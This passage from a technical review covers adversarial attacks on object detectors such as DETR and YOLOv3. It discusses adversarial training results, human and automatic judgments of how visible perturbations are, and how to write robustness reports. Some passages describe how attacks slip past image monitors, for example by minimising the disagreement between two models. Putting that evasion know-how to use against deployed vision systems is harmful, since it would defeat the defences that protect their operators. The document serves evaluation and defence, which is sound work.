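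For an attacker without access to the weights, queries seem to find weaknesses in DETR that transfer alone misses. Jayasundara and colleagues quote an mAP of 6.0 under GARSDC, compared with 12.7 to 28.6 under attacks that relied on transfer alone. They group GARSDC with the transfer attacks, but it only starts from substitute models and then queries its target thousands of times. Their comparison has no GARSDC result for DINO, where such a search would be most informative.

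Even a direct attack's measured effect can depend on the size at which the images are tested. Winter and colleagues tried AFOG, an earlier white-box attack on transformers, against DETR. The mAP was 13.23 when they tested the images at the size the attack had used, but 66.56 after they resized them to their original dimensions, so they left AFOG out of the benchmark. Jayasundara and colleagues follow AFOG's experimental set-up and don't test whether their own perturbations still work after resizing.

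### Training on several kinds of attack

If one attack reveals only some of a detector's weaknesses, training against that attack should leave others in place. Winter and colleagues tested this with adversarial training, which means training a detector further on attacked images with the correct boxes and labels. They trained copies of YOLOv3 on images from different attacks and tested each copy against eight versions of the four attacks.

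The last two columns of this table summarise their mAP figures for the eight versions:

| Training images | Clean images | Worst result under attack | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 75.8 | 8.3 | 31.3 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 27.3 | 49.4 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 49.4 | 64.1 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 65.0 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 64.8 | 69.7 |

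OSFD was the best single attack to train on, but a detector trained on it remained weak against strong mislabelling by EBAD. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images raised mAP in that test from 53.5 to 64.8 and lowered it by only half a point on clean images. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to the attacks' different aims, since OSFD mostly disturbs where the detector finds objects and EBAD disturbs how it labels them. CAA is also a mislabelling attack, but mixing it with OSFD helped less, so the strength of the EBAD images probably matters too.

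The mixture is better overall, with a much better worst case and small losses elsewhere. Training on OSFD alone gave slightly higher scores on clean images and against some weaker attacks, and training on PhantomSponges alone gave the best protection against PhantomSponges. The mixture therefore doesn't dominate these alternatives in the multi-objective sense.

Adding unattacked images to the training set reduced robustness far more than it improved performance on clean images. Cutting the share of CAA images from 100% to 25% lowered mAP against OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0 and raised the score on clean images by about 2 points. However, some of the apparent robustness comes from training on images from the test domain. Training on unattacked VOC2007 images alone raised mAP against a weak version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7, because the original detector had been trained only on COCO.

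The test images appear to come from attacks on the original detectors rather than the retrained ones. After training on OSFD, YOLOv3 scored 73.6 against weak EBAD images and 73.5 on clean ones, which would be odd if the attack had been rerun on the retrained detector. An attacker who searched again could do more damage. Training on the mixture also helped against attacks it did not include. Compared with training on unattacked images, it raised mAP from 17.1 to 69.6 against CAA with ε = 30, but only from 63.9 to 67.4 against PhantomSponges.

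Training a detector to resist faint noise may not protect it against patches. *PBCAT* (2025) trains detectors on perturbations that include patches. Its version of FCOS reached an average precision of 58.0% under one patch attack, 28.1 points above a version trained only on L-infinity-bounded noise. It also made DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, more robust. A tester who trains a detector against one type of perturbation should therefore retest it against the others.

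### What people and monitors notice

The size axis of a front is supposed to represent how noticeable a perturbation is, but attacks can rank differently depending on how size is measured. In the CEA benchmark, OSFD had the lowest L-infinity norm of all the attacks, changing no pixel value by more than 7 levels. However, its LPIPS score (lower means more similar images) was 0.19, against 0.11 for EBAD with a limit of 10. Winter and colleagues say that the images agree with LPIPS, with OSFD's changes more visible than EBAD's.

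They found that L2 followed LPIPS more closely than L-infinity did, which gives some support to the many attacks that minimise L2. Judging by eye, they found perturbations with an LPIPS below 0.2 hardly noticeable and saw visible marks above 0.3, but they did not test these thresholds on other people. Visibility also varied so much between images that the same attack can be nearly invisible on one photograph and obvious on another. For CAA with ε = 30, LPIPS averaged 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13.

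Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, did ask people. They attacked an image classifier, not a detector, and tried to make it label cats as dogs. They compared four black-box attacks that use confidence scores:

- SimBA changes individual pixel values.
- SimBA-DCT changes the strengths of wave-like patterns.
- Square Attack changes square blocks.
- ECLIPSE, their own attack, estimates a gradient and blurs it, so that neighbouring pixels change together.

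In a survey, 127 people rated images from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very much visible). All four attacks had the same L-infinity limit, 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A separate test, with a limit of 0.1, measured how well an automatic detector could recognise altered images from their frequency patterns. The table gives the detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks an altered image as more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

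| Attack | Ratings of 0 or 1 | AUC of the automatic detector | Lost less than 0.3 confidence after JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 82.3% | 0.73 | 4.7% |
| ECLIPSE | 62.6% | 0.50 | 89.3% |
| SimBA | 27.2% | 0.63 | 4.0% |
| Square Attack | 8.9% | 0.96 | 26.7% |

These attacks are equal under the L-infinity norm, but people found some easier to notice than others. SimBA-DCT was the hardest for people to notice, yet the automatic detector recognised it more easily than SimBA, which most people could see. An attack that minimises one measure of visibility can therefore become more conspicuous by another.

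More than half of the survey's participants called Square Attack's images "very much visible". This matters for detectors because PRFA is a version of Square Attack with the same perturbation limit of 0.05. The images, patterns and task differ, so the finding doesn't carry over directly, but it casts doubt on whether this limit makes a perturbation imperceptible.

The survey has its own weaknesses. It asked people how altered an image looked, which prompted them to look for changes, and people who had not heard of adversarial examples gave even clean images higher scores. Most participants were probably under 30. Panebianco and colleagues trained the automatic detector separately on examples of each attack, an advantage that a real monitor may lack because the type of attack may not be known in advance.

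ECLIPSE did well on all three tests but needed many queries, with a median of 8,125. Its robustness to compression is easy to overstate, because nearly nine in ten of its images lost less than 0.3 confidence but only 18.7% lost less than 0.05.

Some monitors detect attacks from model outputs rather than from the perturbation itself. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of two models and flags an image when they disagree too much. With Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, it flagged every image from an attack on Faster R-CNN. Halving the perturbation's L2 norm wouldn't help the attacker if the two models still disagreed too much. The attacker would need to mislead both models in the same way, so the natural objective to minimise would be their disagreement.

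### Comparing at equal success or equal visibility

Most comparisons give every attack the same limit on perturbation size and then report success and visibility. In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes weak attacks look stealthy. They tested transfer attacks on image classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs.

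With perturbations limited to 16 levels out of 255, PGD, a basic gradient attack, succeeded 32% of the time with an LPIPS of 0.155, while OPS, a much stronger attack, succeeded 96% of the time with an LPIPS of 0.293. PGD seems stealthier at this limit, but OPS could trade some of its success for lower visibility by using a smaller limit. Dai and colleagues therefore ran the attacks at limits from 2 to 32 levels and plotted a curve for each attack. To match PGD's 32% success rate, the stronger attacks needed much smaller perturbations, and they scored better than PGD on the visibility measures.

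An add-on called ST penalises the largest pixel change during an attack. Adding it to the MI-FGSM attack lowered LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 and raised the success rate from 42.9% to 44.2%. The largest change generally still reached the limit, but ST's developers suggest that fewer pixels reached it, a difference that the L-infinity norm can't show.

Dai and colleagues conclude that the apparent conflict between success and stealth is largely an effect of the fixed limit. That holds when choosing between attacks, because a better attack can improve both, but their curves still show a trade-off for any single attack. They used nine measures of image quality but no human judges, and their success rates include the substitute model as one of eight targets.

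The argument also applies to detectors, although the experiments do not cover them. On DETR, OSFD made on YOLOv3 dominated CAA with ε = 30, because it did more damage (89.5% against 54.7%) with a lower LPIPS (0.19 against 0.31). EBAD with ε = 10 had an even lower LPIPS than OSFD, so comparing the two depends on how OSFD would perform at that level of visibility, but the benchmark ran OSFD at only one strength.

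Comparing two detectors at one matched point isn't enough, because their curves can cross:

| L2 size | Lowest overlap found on X | Lowest overlap found on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In this invented example, detector X looks more fragile at a perturbation size of 4, but detector Y looks more fragile at 2 and 8. The ranking also depends on the level of damage chosen when the detectors are compared by the perturbation needed to cause equal damage. Among the sizes tested, reaching an overlap of 0.7 requires a larger perturbation on X, while reaching 0.5 requires a larger one on Y.

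### What a robustness report should contain

A useful report would give the whole curve for each detector, showing the lowest remaining overlap found at each of several sizes. It could also include the hypervolume, but the curve is still needed because detectors with different curves, such as X and Y, could have similar hypervolumes. For each size, the tester should take the best result from several attacks, including at least one designed for that type of detector. The results for DINO and DETR show that using the same attack on both can create a difference that mostly disappears when each is tested with the attack that suits it. Reporting APloc and CSR would also show whether the detector misses objects, mislabels them or detects objects that aren't there.

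The report should also give the number of queries used for each curve, preferably with curves for several query counts. If the overlap at size 4 is 0.6 after 1,000 queries, 0.4 after 4,000 and 0.39 after 10,000, running the search longer would probably lower it only slightly. If it is still falling quickly at 10,000, the detector is probably weaker than the curve suggests. Random noise of the same size is a useful control because it shows how much of the damage requires a search.

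Searches that rely on chance need repeating, and the report should show the spread separately for repeated runs, for different images and, where possible, for separately trained copies of the detector. Five runs on one street scene show how reliable the search is on that scene, but not on others. An average over images should come with the individual curves, or at least the worst few, because a detector that resists attacks on most images can still fail badly on one.

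The tester can measure visibility with L0, L2 and L-infinity, which take almost no computation, and with LPIPS, which requires no queries to the detector. A small panel of people could also rate a sample of the images, mixed with clean ones to measure how often people suspect an unaltered photograph. If the deployed system has a monitor, the tester should run it on the same images and report how many it flags, along with its false alarms on clean images. These tests should all use the image as the system would receive it, after any resizing and compression.
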